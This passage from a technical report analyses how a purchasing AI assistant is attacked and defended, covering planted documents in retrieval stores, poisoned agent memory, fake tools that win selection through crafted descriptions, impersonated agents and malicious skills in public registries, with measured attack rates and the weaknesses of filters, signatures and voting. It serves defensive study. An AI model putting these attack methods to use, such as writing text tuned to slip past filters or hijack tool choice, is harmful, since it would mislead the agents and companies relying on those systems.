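An operator can defend against a planted document when it enters the store, after the retriever selects it, while the reader processes it, or when the system chooses an answer. Researchers have mostly tested these defences on small reader models, often with one or two planted texts per question. The reported success rates are therefore more useful for understanding how each defence works than for predicting how well it would protect the purchasing assistant.

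### Controlling what enters the store

The simplest control is a list of sites the crawler may visit. If the assistant's crawler read only manufacturers' sites and a few established review magazines, an anonymous page would never enter the ranking. An attacker who knew the list would have to get text onto one of those sites, for example through a comment section.

Limiting retrieval to a list of sources reduces coverage. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the extreme case of no retrieved texts. On one set of short-answer questions, Llama 2 7B answered 2 percent correctly without search results and 61 percent with ten. A short list would keep some of that benefit but lose much of it for new laptops and new resellers, which established sites have not covered yet.

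A company can instead keep the listed sites in one store and the open web in another, and let the web store influence fewer decisions. The web store might suggest a reseller, but the reseller's bank details would have to come from the store of listed sites. This fails if the attacker can write to both stores, which was also the weakness of the second copy that Pereira and colleagues tested.

Provenance allows finer distinctions than two stores do. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of security for agents, proposes signing every stored item together with its time and its author's identity. The agent then discards any retrieved item whose signature is missing or invalid. The survey is too optimistic in presenting this as a way to eliminate poisoning of the store. Checking signatures keeps out text that was added by an irregular route or altered after signing. But an injection-only adversary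 usually uses the regular route, and the company's crawler would sign a planted page like any other.

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) tested whether signing entries protects an agent's memory of company policies, such as spending limits. Without signatures, false entries written straight into the database produced the attacker's answer in 93 to 100 percent of 15 scenarios. Signing reduced this to zero, even though the attacker knew everything about the system except the secret key. But when a legitimate user planted the entries through ordinary conversation, the system signed them and the attack still succeeded 93 to 100 percent of the time. Accuracy on clean questions was 90 percent with or without signing.

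Signatures also don't reveal a text's origin when an agent saves a claim from a planted page as its own note, because the agent's signature on the note is valid. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) therefore records which earlier entries influenced each new one and weights each link by its strength. The system refuses a sensitive action, such as a payment, if the action's justification traces back to an outside source through links weighted above a cut-off. Against three kinds of scripted attack, signatures alone stopped one, while signatures combined with these records stopped all three.

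The weights are estimates, and they may shrink as a claim passes through several rewrites. In one of Ouyang and Hou's examples, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link has 0.7 times the weight of the one before. The fifth link has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22, so a cut-off of 0.3 would exclude it and break the trail. Ouyang and Hou did not address attackers who probe the system and adjust to it, leaving that for later work.

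*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes a system that labels each text by the channel through which it arrived, instead of estimating influence. Anything the agent derives from an untrusted text is also labeled untrusted. Untrusted text can inform an answer, but it cannot trigger a payment or similar action unless two independent trusted parties confirm the relevant detail or the user approves that exact action.

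In tests on eight models, attacks that disguised a text's origin succeeded 47 percent of the time against Louck's version of an ancestry-based defence and never against the new design. Attackers who knew the design also failed. The design allowed every legitimate action that had the required confirmations. But a person would always have to approve an order from a reseller that the assistant knows only from the web, and searching the open web was meant to add such resellers. The design also depends on correct labels. It doesn't prevent biased answers, which Louck found were still common under every defence tested, so the assistant could still recommend the wrong laptop.

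### Filtering the retrieved texts

A planted text has to match the question and lead the model to one particular answer, so it tends to have a high concentration of words related to both. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter based on this tendency. A small language model first answers the question from each retrieved text alone. Software then counts how often words related to the question or to that answer occur in the text, and divides by the number of different words in it. The filter drops any text that scores 0.2 or more. For example, it would drop a text with 50 different words in which related words occur 12 times, because that text scores 0.24.

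In the tests, the retriever returned two planted texts and two honest ones. On one set of questions, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer 86.4 percent of the time without the filter and 3.0 percent with it. Accuracy under attack with the filter was 77.3 percent, compared with 83.1 percent without an attack or a filter, mainly because the filter also removed some honest texts. A trained classifier that combined word density with three other features raised accuracy to 80.3 percent.

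The cut-off needs careful tuning. On another set of questions with GPT-4, a cut-off of 0.1 let 5 percent of attacks succeed but left accuracy at 62.4 percent. At 0.2, 9 percent of attacks succeeded and accuracy was 84.0 percent. At 0.3, 20 percent succeeded and accuracy was 76.4 percent. Edemacu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the filter, who would have an advantage because the score depends largely on the attacker's own wording. Some honest pages could also score high, such as a price list that contains little except product names and prices.

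Other filters compare the retrieved texts with one another and discard outliers. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) retrieves eight texts and forms all 56 possible sets of three. An encoder turns each set into a list of numbers, treated as the coordinates of a point. The method then finds the smallest ball, centred on one of these points, that contains more than half of the points, and gives the reader a weighted average of the three texts in the set at its centre.

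If one of the eight texts is planted, 35 of the 56 sets exclude it, so most sets are clean. If two are planted, only 20 sets are clean and the guarantee no longer applies. Even with one planted text, the guarantee only limits how far the numbers can move. A page with a false price may differ from an honest page by a single digit, which barely changes those numbers but can change the order.

### Why perplexity checks give conflicting results

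Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, so fluent prose scores low and garbled text scores high. Edemacu and colleagues consider perplexity filters too unreliable to use alone, although their own classifier includes perplexity as a feature. Tan, Zheng and colleagues say that RAGuard, a 2025 defence that combines perplexity with a similarity check, is effective. Lee and Kim's filter, described earlier, caught nearly all of their varied groups of planted documents.

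The conflict probably arose because the filters were looking for opposite things in different kinds of text. Some attacks replace individual words to improve a text's ranking, which tends to make it awkward and surprising. In others, a language model writes the whole passage, which can make it more predictable than human prose. A filter for surprising text would catch the first kind and miss the second, while Lee and Kim's filter flagged predictable text. Confirming this would require testing both filters on the same planted and honest texts. An operator who used both filters would probably lose many honest pages, since product reviews range from clumsy personal accounts to polished copy written by a language model.

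Attackers who know about such checks can get past them. In one of Sharma's tests, the defence looked for banned words, roughly measured how predictable the text was, and searched for unusual meaning. Fluent false policies written with these checks in mind succeeded in all 15 scenarios.

Sharma also argues that no fixed filter that judges texts only by their content can guarantee protection, because an attacker can always write a false claim in fluent, relevant prose. The proof applies to filters that score wording and relevance. It does not rule out a filter that checks texts against the right answer, but a system that already had the answer would have little need for the document store.

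Using a language model as the judge does not solve the problem. Louck had models score memory entries for malice and tried different cut-offs. When the cut-off let every legitimate action through, 25.9 percent of the attacks that disguised their origin also succeeded. Reducing that to less than 5 percent meant blocking two thirds of the legitimate actions.

### Detecting an attack inside the reader

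A language model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) found in *RevPRAG* that these numbers differ depending on whether the model is about to give a correct answer or one that an attacker planted. They record the activations in every layer at the last token of the input. A small neural network, trained on examples of both kinds, compares this record with 100 labelled examples and gives it the label of the closest one.

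Across five models and three sets of questions, the method caught 97.0 to 99.9 percent of planted answers and wrongly flagged 0.1 to 7.0 percent of correct ones. It doesn't change the answers, so its drawback on clean questions is false alarms, which could still be a burden if attacks are rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is planted, and the method catches 98 percent of planted answers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Among 100,000 answers, it would raise 98 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9 percent of its alarms would be real.

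The detector worked about equally well whether one or all five of the retrieved texts were planted, an important advantage over methods that need a majority of honest texts. However, it requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents its model would depend on the provider to run the detector. Tan, Luan and colleagues trained and tested it on known attacks but did not test it against attackers trying to evade it.

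The questions were also mostly about established facts, so the detector may work partly by detecting conflicts between a planted text and what the model learned in training. No such conflict would arise over a reseller that opened last week, because the model would have learned nothing about it. The method therefore needs testing on recent information before anyone relies on it for new products.

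### Answering from each text separately

When a reader receives ten texts together, one planted text can affect how it interprets the other nine. RobustRAG (Xiang et al.) prevents this by having the reader answer from each text separately and then combining the answers. The simplest combination is a majority vote, which works when the possible answers are fixed in advance.

Suppose the assistant asks whether a reseller ships within two days, and the ten separate answers are eight yes and two no. A planted text that enters the top ten adds a no and pushes out an honest text. At worst, the honest text was a yes. One planted text then changes the vote to 7 to 3, two change it to 6 to 4, and three produce a tie. More generally, if the winner has a votes and the runner-up has b, t planted texts cannot change the result as long as

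a − b > 2t.

Here 8 − 2 = 6, so the certificate covers two planted texts. Much like the voting certificates for graphs, it holds no matter what the texts contain, even if the attacker knows the method.

This calculation is more cautious than necessary, because an adversary who can only add texts pushes out the lowest-ranked ones first. Xiang and colleagues therefore remove the t lowest-ranked honest texts and check whether the winner's lead among the rest is greater than t. If the two no votes came from the texts ranked ninth and tenth, four planted texts would push out those two and two yes votes. Yes would still win 6 to 4, so the certificate would cover four planted texts instead of two.

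Free-form answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "two days" and "ships within 48 hours." RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each one, and asks the model to write a final answer using only the common keywords. Counting exact wording can let a minority win. In a small test by Sharma, the attack succeeded 93.3 percent of the time when the system counted identical wording and 13.3 percent when it counted answers by meaning. Honest answers split the vote because their phrasing varied, while the false claim was always worded in much the same way.

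With one planted text among ten, the defense by Xiang and colleagues guaranteed correct answers to 69 percent of multiple-choice questions for Llama 2 7B. Its accuracy without an attack was 78 percent, compared with 79 percent for the undefended system. For short free-form answers to similar questions, it guaranteed only 34 percent, although accuracy without an attack rose from 61 to 64 percent. The defense reduced the quality of long answers more, with its keyword method lowering the score for short biographies from 71.8 to 62.2 out of 100.

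Reading each text separately also prevents the model from combining facts across texts. If one page gives a laptop's price and another gives the delivery charge, the model can't work out the total from either page alone. Reading texts in groups of three helps, but a single planted text can then corrupt the answer for its group.

### Keeping the texts that agree

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers only to decide which texts to keep. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then finds the largest set of texts whose answers do not contradict one another, favoring higher-ranked texts to break ties. It gives that set to the reader, which can still combine facts from different pages.

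The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini with ten texts, one of which contained planted instructions.

| | No attack | Planted text ranked first | Planted text ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions, no defence | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| Short questions, RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| Short questions, ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |
| Biographies, no defence | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
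| Biographies, RobustRAG | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| Biographies, ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG lost almost no accuracy on clean questions here, but its guarantee is weaker than that of a vote count. It assumes that at most a fifth of the texts are planted, that there are many texts, and that the contradiction checker seldom makes mistakes. With eight honest texts, the guarantee requires the checker to wrongly flag fewer than about 6 percent of honest pairs as contradictory.

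Honest texts may agree on questions with one right answer, but honest reviewers often disagree about which laptop is best, and a planted page can praise a laptop without contradicting any of them. Shen and colleagues argue that an attacker who wants a particular result must depart from what the honest texts say. Their argument is more convincing when the planted page gives a false delivery time than when it adds another favourable review.

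How much a defence lowers accuracy on clean questions also depends on which model reads the retrieved texts. Tan, Zheng and colleagues compared several defences on the same questions, with about a fifth of the eight retrieved texts planted. TrustRAG, one of the methods in the table, filters texts using their meaning and what the model learned in training.

| Defence | Mistral-7B: correct, no attack | Correct, attack | Attack succeeded | Vicuna-7B: correct, no attack | Correct, attack | Attack succeeded |
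|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 26% | 46% | 67% | 31% | 45% |
| RobustRAG | 67% | 66% | 9% | 48% | 40% | 8% |
| TrustRAG | 65% | 62% | 3% | 51% | 49% | 6% |
| PRA-RAG | 60% | 62% | 1% | 53% | 49% | 1% |

With no planted documents, RobustRAG raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by 6 points and lowered Vicuna-7B's by 19. A company would therefore have to measure the defense's effect on accuracy with its own model, and again whenever it changed models.

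### Random samples from a signed memory

Sharma adds a vote to signed memory to deal with legitimate users who plant false entries. The system retrieves 20 signed entries, picks five at random and answers from those. It does this five times and takes the majority result. If one of the 20 entries is planted, each sample includes it with probability 5/20, and the attack needs it to appear in at least three of the five samples. The probability of that is

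10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.104.

The attack succeeded in 8.0 percent of 450 trials, below the limit of 10.4 percent. The limit rises to 40 percent with two planted entries and 68 percent with three. When the memory held only ten honest entries, the attack succeeded 37.8 percent of the time with a single planted entry. The combined system answered 85 percent of clean questions correctly, 5 percentage points less than signing alone.

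These results depend on a second model that labels each answer correct, malicious or neither before the vote. A company with a model that accurate could simply reject the malicious answers. The measured rate is therefore probably optimistic for questions such as which reseller is reliable, where the correct answer is not known in advance.

### When planted texts hold most of the places

No method of combining answers can help once planted texts are the majority, unless it has other information. Suppose six of ten texts name reseller A as the cheapest and four name reseller B. The planted texts could be the six or the four. A rule that considers only the texts gives the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Following the majority is right when the four are planted, so it must be wrong when the six are. Consistent with this, Xiang and colleagues found that their guarantee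 fell to zero when five of ten texts were planted.

Many of the ten honest places may add no votes, because a page can match the question without answering it. If a new reseller has one useful review and the other honest pages give no answer, two planted texts win by two votes to one. Voting, too, is therefore weakest on questions with few honest sources, the data voids described earlier.

A text's search rank could help a defence decide how much to trust it. Shen and colleagues argue that higher-ranked pages deserve more trust because search engine developers have spent more than two decades making high positions hard to manipulate. Their sampling method, which favours such pages, still performed reasonably when 20 of 50 texts were planted, but all 20 were at the bottom of the ranking. Xiang and colleagues do not rely on rank because attackers can influence it.

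Both positions make sense for different systems. A web search engine can take a site's reputation into account. But in a store that ranks texts only by how well they match the question, a high rank is no evidence that a text is trustworthy.

### Agreement and independence

Voting methods treat agreement as evidence, but eight reviews that copy one press release provide little more evidence than one. The same is true of replies from agents that have all read the same review. A certificate does not distinguish copied agreement from independent agreement. It guarantees that a few planted texts cannot change the answer, even if that answer was already wrong.

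Copying also lets an attacker change more votes than the certificate assumes. Suppose a manufacturer plants one press release and four honest sites repeat it. The attacker has added one document but changed five votes, which could turn the 8 to 2 vote in the earlier example into 3 to 7. The number t must therefore count every text that the attack influences, which is much harder to estimate than the number the attacker writes.

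Counting one vote per publisher would help against an attacker who fills a single site with pages. But the four honest sites that repeated the press release would still count as four votes, and an attacker can cheaply register more domains. As Bara's proof showed for agents' reports, the company cannot tell from wording alone whether two sources are independent. It needs to know who owns each site and where each claim first appeared. It could also give more weight to sources with their own evidence, such as a laboratory that publishes its measurements or a customer with a delivery record, if it can check that the evidence is real.

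Louck's solution is stricter: the operator decides beforehand which parties count as trusted and independent. For example, the company's supplier register and the bank might both have to confirm a new account before the assistant pays it. An attacker who published a hundred pages with a false account number would still have neither confirmation. This works well for facts that such parties record, but not for judgments such as which laptop is best for forty employees.

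Provenance shows where a claim came from but doesn't establish whether it is true. A manufacturer can sign a data sheet that exaggerates battery life, while an anonymous customer may report it accurately. A signature may also make a false claim more persuasive. But the company can still use provenance to trace what relied on a false claim and to count the manufacturer's ten pages as one source with a stake in the claim.

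When there are too few independent sources, the assistant can decline to answer, but attackers can then try to make it decline. Three planted texts were enough to turn a vote of 8 to 2 into a tie, so a manufacturer that cannot get its own laptop recommended might still stop the assistant from recommending a rival's.

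## Fake tools and skills in open registries

A fake tool is a tool, skill or service endpoint (an address where a program answers requests) that someone publishes so that agents will use it and serve the publisher's hidden aim. It can take work from an honest tool, mislead the agent with its output, or run harmful code. When the purchasing assistant reads ten pages about a laptop, the honest pages can outweigh a planted one. It rarely has that protection with tools, because it usually picks one tool for a job and relies on what it returns. Most evidence on how agents choose tools and react to their output comes from laboratory tests, while the evidence on harmful code comes largely from skills in public registries.

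### How a newcomer wins the choice

An agent with access to thousands of tools cannot read every description for every task. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how such an agent selects a tool in two steps. A retriever first finds the k tools whose entries best match the task, using the same kind of relevance score that ranks documents. The language model then reads the names and descriptions of those tools and picks one.

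Neither step checks what a tool does. The publisher writes the name and description, and a new tool's relevance score depends only on the task and that text. An attacker can therefore publish a tool that outranks existing ones without changing their entries or even knowing what they contain. The existing tools stay in the registry, but the agent stops using them.

The attacker that Shi and colleagues studied can publish one tool. It knows the kind of task it wants its tool to be chosen for, such as price comparison, but not how users will word their requests. It cannot see the other tools, the retriever, the model or the number of tools retrieved (k), and it cannot send test questions to the system.

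They tested this attacker on collections of 199 and 9,650 honest tools, with seven tasks per collection and 100 wordings of each task. Without the fake tool, GPT-4o chose a suitable tool at least 98 percent of the time. With it, GPT-4o chose the fake tool 96 percent of the time in the small collection and 85 percent in the large one. The single fake tool ranked in the top five for 95 percent of requests in the large collection, so thousands of honest tools gave little protection. The models tested all date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may choose differently.

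When the fake tool's description only matched the task, the retriever always found it, but the model chose it just 5 percent of the time. To succeed, the attack also had to influence how the model compared similar tools. Two methods of training models to ignore planted instructions failed to stop it. A perplexity filter set to flag fewer than 1 percent of genuine tools missed 86 percent of the fake descriptions written by a language model.

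*MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu et al., 2025) catalogues 31 types of attack on systems that use MCP and sorts them into harmful text in tools, harmful text in outside data, hostile users, and weaknesses of language models. In its tests of tool choice, descriptions that disparaged an existing tool diverted the agent in 8 to 10 out of 10 runs, and descriptions that praised the new tool did so in 5 to 9. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, since eight successes are compatible with a true rate between about 44 and 97 percent.

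A fake tool can also affect an agent that never calls it, because the agent still reads its description. In two tests by Guo, Liu and colleagues, one tool's description changed how the agent used another tool, 7 times out of 10 in one test and 8 times out of 10 in the other. Every tool the company installs therefore adds a stranger's text to the assistant's input.

### What a tool can do once the agent calls it

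In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 2,000 attack cases, with working tools connected through MCP. They built 405 attack tools by modifying legitimate ones and gave the agents 65 ordinary tasks, such as finding a park or searching for research papers. The attack success rate, averaged over 12 types of attack, was 40 percent overall and ranged from 20 percent for Llama 3.1 8B to 61 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1.

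The table shows the five attacks that used a single method. The other seven combined methods.

| Method | Average of ten models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the tool's description | 20.2% | 48.9% |
| A request for information the tool did not need | 76.5% | 98.8% |
| Output that posed as a message from the user | 45.7% | 0.3% |
| Output that posed as an error message | 39.2% | 1.3% |
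| Instructions in data that an honest tool retrieved | 20.0% | 30.0% |

GPT-5 almost never fell for the false output, yet it nearly always gave a tool information the tool didn't need. This attack may have worked so well because filling in a tool's input fields is a normal part of using it. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the extra field was only for the name of the agent's model, so the high rate doesn't show that agents would hand over a password as readily.

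Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable, because carrying out the attacker's task also takes skill with tools. GPT-5 does not fit this pattern well. It completed 84 percent of its users' tasks under attack, close to DeepSeek-V3.1's 86 percent, but only 37 percent of the attacks on it succeeded.

They also tried a defence in which a separate model looks for risky tool use. It cut the average attack success rate from 40 to 29 percent, but the share of users' tasks completed also fell, from 57 to 49 percent. With GPT-5, attack success fell by only 4 points, while task completion fell by 14. Blocking a call that includes an unnecessary field also blocks the useful part of the call. Zhang and colleagues suggest cleaning the request before passing it on. For the purchasing assistant, that would mean sending a price-comparison tool only the laptop's model number.

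These attacks tried to make the agent do something outside its task or reveal information. A fake price-comparison tool could instead return a false price, with no instruction for a detector to find. The results on planted documents suggest that this would be harder for models to resist. The assistant can guard against it by checking the price with the seller before ordering.

### When a stranger answers in a known agent's place

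Even if the assistant chooses an honest agent, the reply may come from a different one. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, August 2026) examines systems that pass work through a fixed series of agents. Such systems often identify an agent only by its position, so they treat whatever program answers at the research step as the researcher. When they retry a failed call, they don't check that the same program answers.

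Bappy and colleagues looked for this weakness in 147 records of ordinary benchmark runs, with no attacker involved, and found it in 77. In 45 of the records, agents repeated tool calls after errors without checking who was replying. The records came from systems of only one or two agents. They show that a check was missing, but not that an outsider could have exploited that.

Bappy and colleagues then built a system of ten agents and replaced some of them with hostile ones. Across three models, later agents accepted the hostile agent's message and passed it on in 76 to 78 percent of runs. This attack reduced the accuracy of the final answers less than the other attacks in the study did. The researchers attribute the smaller loss to reviewing agents that filtered out some of the false content.

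Replacing an agent takes more access than adding one. An injection-only adversary could get the same result only if the system sends the new agent a request, for instance because it looks for any suitable agent after a failed call. The company can prevent this by recording the public key of each agent it deals with, which a signed agent card can supply, and requiring a signature from that key on every reply, including replies to retried calls. If the key is different, the assistant should treat the sender as an unknown agent.

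### Malicious skills in public registries

Harmful code is a particular risk with skills because their programs typically run on the user's own machine with all of the user's privileges. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how common malicious skills were, using 98,380 skills they collected in January 2026 from two registries that list skills from public code repositories without vetting them.

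A search for suspicious code and instructions flagged 4,287 skills. Liu and colleagues ran each one for up to 60 seconds in an isolated environment that contained fake passwords and keys, and recorded what it did. Two researchers then independently reviewed the 762 skills that did something suspicious and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16 percent of the collection. After the team reported them, the registries removed or delisted all 157.

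One actor published 85 of the 157 (54.1 percent), all from the same template and each imitating a different brand. Without that actor, the rate would have been 0.07 percent, so one campaign can more than double the measured rate.

Of the problems that Liu and colleagues found in the malicious skills, 84 percent were in the file of instructions for the agent and less than 9 percent were in program files. A scanner that checks only programs would miss most of them. In one case, someone copied a legitimate skill almost exactly and added three lines that made it upload the user's files.

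Registries that screen skills still host malicious ones. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned 150,108 distinct skills from seven registries and flagged 620, of which the researchers confirmed 400 as malicious by hand. Of those 400, 262 came from three registries that already ran or claimed to run security checks. One of the three, the OpenClaw agent's registry ClawHub, used its own moderation system and VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs. Another, Skills.sh, used scanners from three security companies.

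Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, collected 703 malicious skills by following up public reports and searching ClawHub and its mirrors. They used the version histories of the code repositories to recover skills that ClawHub had already removed. In 86 percent of cases, the skill contained instructions for the user or agent to install a supposedly necessary program first. The skills came from 50 accounts, two of which had published 81 percent of them.

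### Why the counts differ

Two more studies give different numbers. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) reports a scan of three marketplaces. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) covers every skill that ClawHub had ever hosted up to early February. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues work for Snyk, a security company that develops a scanner for skills.

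| Study | Skills examined | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Wang and colleagues | 150,108 | 400 | 0.27% |
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 | 131 | 0.10% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Guo, Jia and colleagues | known cases only | 703 | none |

The largest count does not measure prevalence, because Guo, Jia and colleagues set out to collect known malicious skills. The other counts are all lower bounds, because nobody reviewed the skills that the scanners did not flag.

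The studies also required different kinds of proof. Liu and colleagues counted a skill as malicious only if it misbehaved during testing. They reviewed a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates and found that 93 percent contained triggers that had never fired during the test, and 1.9 percent were real attacks that the test had missed. If that sample is typical, they missed about 80 attacks among the candidates alone. Wang and colleagues counted skills that reviewers judged malicious, though the registries had not yet confirmed those judgements. When they ran Liu and colleagues' pipeline on 100 known malicious skills, it caught only nine.

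Etteib and colleagues looked mainly at written instructions, so they would have missed attacks that were only in a skill's code. Of the 359 skills they reviewed, 131 were malicious, 80 were tools for security testing, 27 were false alarms, and 121 remained in dispute. They report that 83 percent of alarms were correct, but this figure leaves out the security-testing tools and the disputed skills. Of all the skills they reviewed, 36 percent were confirmed as malicious.

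Results for ClawHub alone vary as widely. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed 76 malicious skills among 3,984 (1.9 percent), but their collection included skills that ClawHub had already removed. Wang and colleagues confirmed 230 among 37,858 (0.6 percent), and Etteib and colleagues confirmed 48 among 30,228 (0.16 percent). ClawHub was growing quickly and removing harmful skills at the time, so timing probably explains some of the gap. Snyk's larger headline figure, that 13.4 percent of skills had a critical security issue, counts skills its scanner flagged rather than skills people confirmed.

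All these percentages are shares of the skills on offer, not of the skills that people install. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical issues in the 100 most popular skills on Skills.sh. But they advise against relying on popularity, because publishers can inflate download counts and some malicious skills had many downloads before they were removed.

### Why most alarms can be false

As with planted answers, false alarms can outnumber correct ones because malicious skills are rare. Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills, of which 0.16 percent are malicious. A scanner that catches 95 percent of malicious skills and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones would raise

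160 × 0.95 = 152 correct alarms and 99,840 × 0.01 ≈ 998 false ones.

About 13 percent of the alarms (152 of 1,150) would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the scanner could wrongly flag at most about 0.15 percent of harmless skills.

In Wang and colleagues' study, the share of the scanner's alarms that were correct dropped in this way, from 95 percent on a test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless skills to 65 percent on the seven registries. The scanner flagged 5 percent of harmless skills in the test set. At that rate, it would have raised about 7,500 false alarms on the registries instead of 220, and the drop would have been much larger. The harmless skills in the test set were probably harder to judge than typical ones, so neither the 95 percent nor the 5 percent figure predicted performance on real registries.

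Guo, Jia and colleagues compared 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded harmless ones. Most of the malicious skills were artificial examples covering a wide range of attacks. The last column of the table applies the results for five configurations to a registry where 0.16 percent of skills are malicious.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Alarms that would be correct |
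|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% | 0.7% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 0.4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | 0.9% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 26% |

The scanner that caught the most malicious skills would produce about 150 false alarms for every correct one. The comparison favours VirusTotal, which looks far more practical. The harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal, so skills that VirusTotal wrongly flags may never have entered the test.

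VirusTotal also caught 88 percent of the 703 real malicious skills, compared with 21.6 percent of the full set. Most of the real ones delivered conventional malware, which antivirus programs recognise well. A registry that chose its scanner by how well it detected past campaigns could therefore be poorly prepared for a publisher that relies on written instructions instead of malware.

Registries can reduce manual review by scanning in stages, as Liu and colleagues did when they narrowed 98,380 skills to 762 before anyone reviewed them by hand. Computing costs little compared with manual review. Etteib and colleagues estimate that the language model in their scan of 134,934 skills cost $34, whereas a person who needed ten minutes per alarm would take about 190 hours to review the 1,150 alarms in the example. At the same alarm rate and time per alarm, SkillsMP, a registry with more than 1.6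 million skills, would need about 3,000 hours of review, and more whenever publishers released new versions.

### Controls before and after installation

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that registries hold back any skill with a critical finding until a person has reviewed it. By their figures, this would have delayed 534 of the 3,984 skills on ClawHub. A long review queue would hurt honest newcomers most. A check at entry also misses any changes a publisher makes later.

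Version pinning protects against later changes to a skill's files if the company checks them against a digital fingerprint of the approved version. For a tool on the publisher's own server, the company can pin the description but not the program behind it. Pinning also doesn't cover material that a skill loads from elsewhere while it runs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9 percent of ClawHub's skills do this. The company could refuse such skills or keep its own copy of the material. It also has to review updates promptly, since the pinned version may contain a security flaw that the publisher has since fixed.

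Signing would expose the copied skill that has three added lines, if the company knew whose signature to expect. It would not stop a hostile publisher from signing a fake tool of its own.

Namespace ownership rules, like those of the official MCP Registry, prevent a stranger from publishing under a reseller's account or domain name. The stranger can still put the reseller's brand elsewhere in a name or description. The actor with 85 imitations exploited familiar brands, so a registry would also need either to check who may use a brand or to display the publisher's verified domain prominently. The purchasing assistant's software could then compare that domain with a list of approved publishers, so the choice would not depend on how the model interprets a name.

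Revocation withdraws a tool after someone finds that it is harmful. Removing it from a registry prevents new installations but leaves existing copies in place. The company therefore needs a list of everything its agents have installed, and software that checks it against the tools that registries have removed and disables any matches. The company should also replace any passwords and keys the tool could have read, because credential theft was among the most common purposes of the malicious skills.

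Removal can be slow. Eight of the 76 malicious skills that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed were still available when they published their report. When two accounts publish most of the malicious skills, blocking those accounts is faster than removing the skills one at a time. But the Snyk researchers also saw malicious skills reappear under new author names, so how well account bans work depends on the limits on false identities. Searching for shared text can help, since the 85 brand imitations had 26 identical lines, but a publisher that knew about the search could vary the wording.

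### Limiting what a tool can reach

Least privilege means giving each tool only the access its job requires. Unlike a scanner, it reduces harm even if nobody has recognised the tool as fake. The price-comparison tool needs a model number and a connection to its own service, but not the company's files, passwords or the ability to place orders. Limited to that access, a fake version could still return a false price, but it could not steal credentials from the machine.

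Asking the user for permission is a weaker form of this control. In the system that Guo, Liu and colleagues tested, the agent needed confirmation before it deleted files or ran code, but it could read and copy files without asking. An attacker who wants a password mainly needs the agent to read the file. Permissions would protect the company better if they depended on how sensitive the data is and where the agent would send it.

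An isolated environment can limit what a skill's code does, but the skill's instructions still enter the model's input and can lead the agent to misuse other tools it is allowed to use. The company can reduce this risk by giving a new skill to a separate agent that has no access to email, payments or shared memory. That agent could compare prices and return only a price and a seller's name, which the purchasing assistant's ordinary software could check before placing an order.

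## Choosing defences for a whole network

The purchasing assistant's owner must defend against false agents, planted documents and fake tools at the same time, with one budget for staff and software. The possible defences limit how many hostile items get in, how much each can sway an output, and how much harm a swayed output can do.

### Number, influence and harm

| | False agents | Planted documents | Fake tools |
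|---|---|---|---|
| How many get in | Fees, trust graphs such as SybilLimit, binding agents to principals | Lists of approved sites | Scanning, review and removal by registries |
| How much each sways the output | One vote per principal | A separate answer from each text, then a vote | Checking a tool's result with a second source |
| How much harm follows | Spending limits, payment after delivery | Rules that stop untrusted text from triggering a payment | Least privilege, isolated environments |

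Provenance records and tool signing are not in the table because they limit nothing by themselves. They provide information that the other defences need, such as which ten pages come from one manufacturer.

Suppose the assistant's answer stays the same as long as no more than t hostile items reach it. Each item costs the attacker c, and a changed answer is worth g to the attacker. The attack then pays if

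g > c(t + 1).

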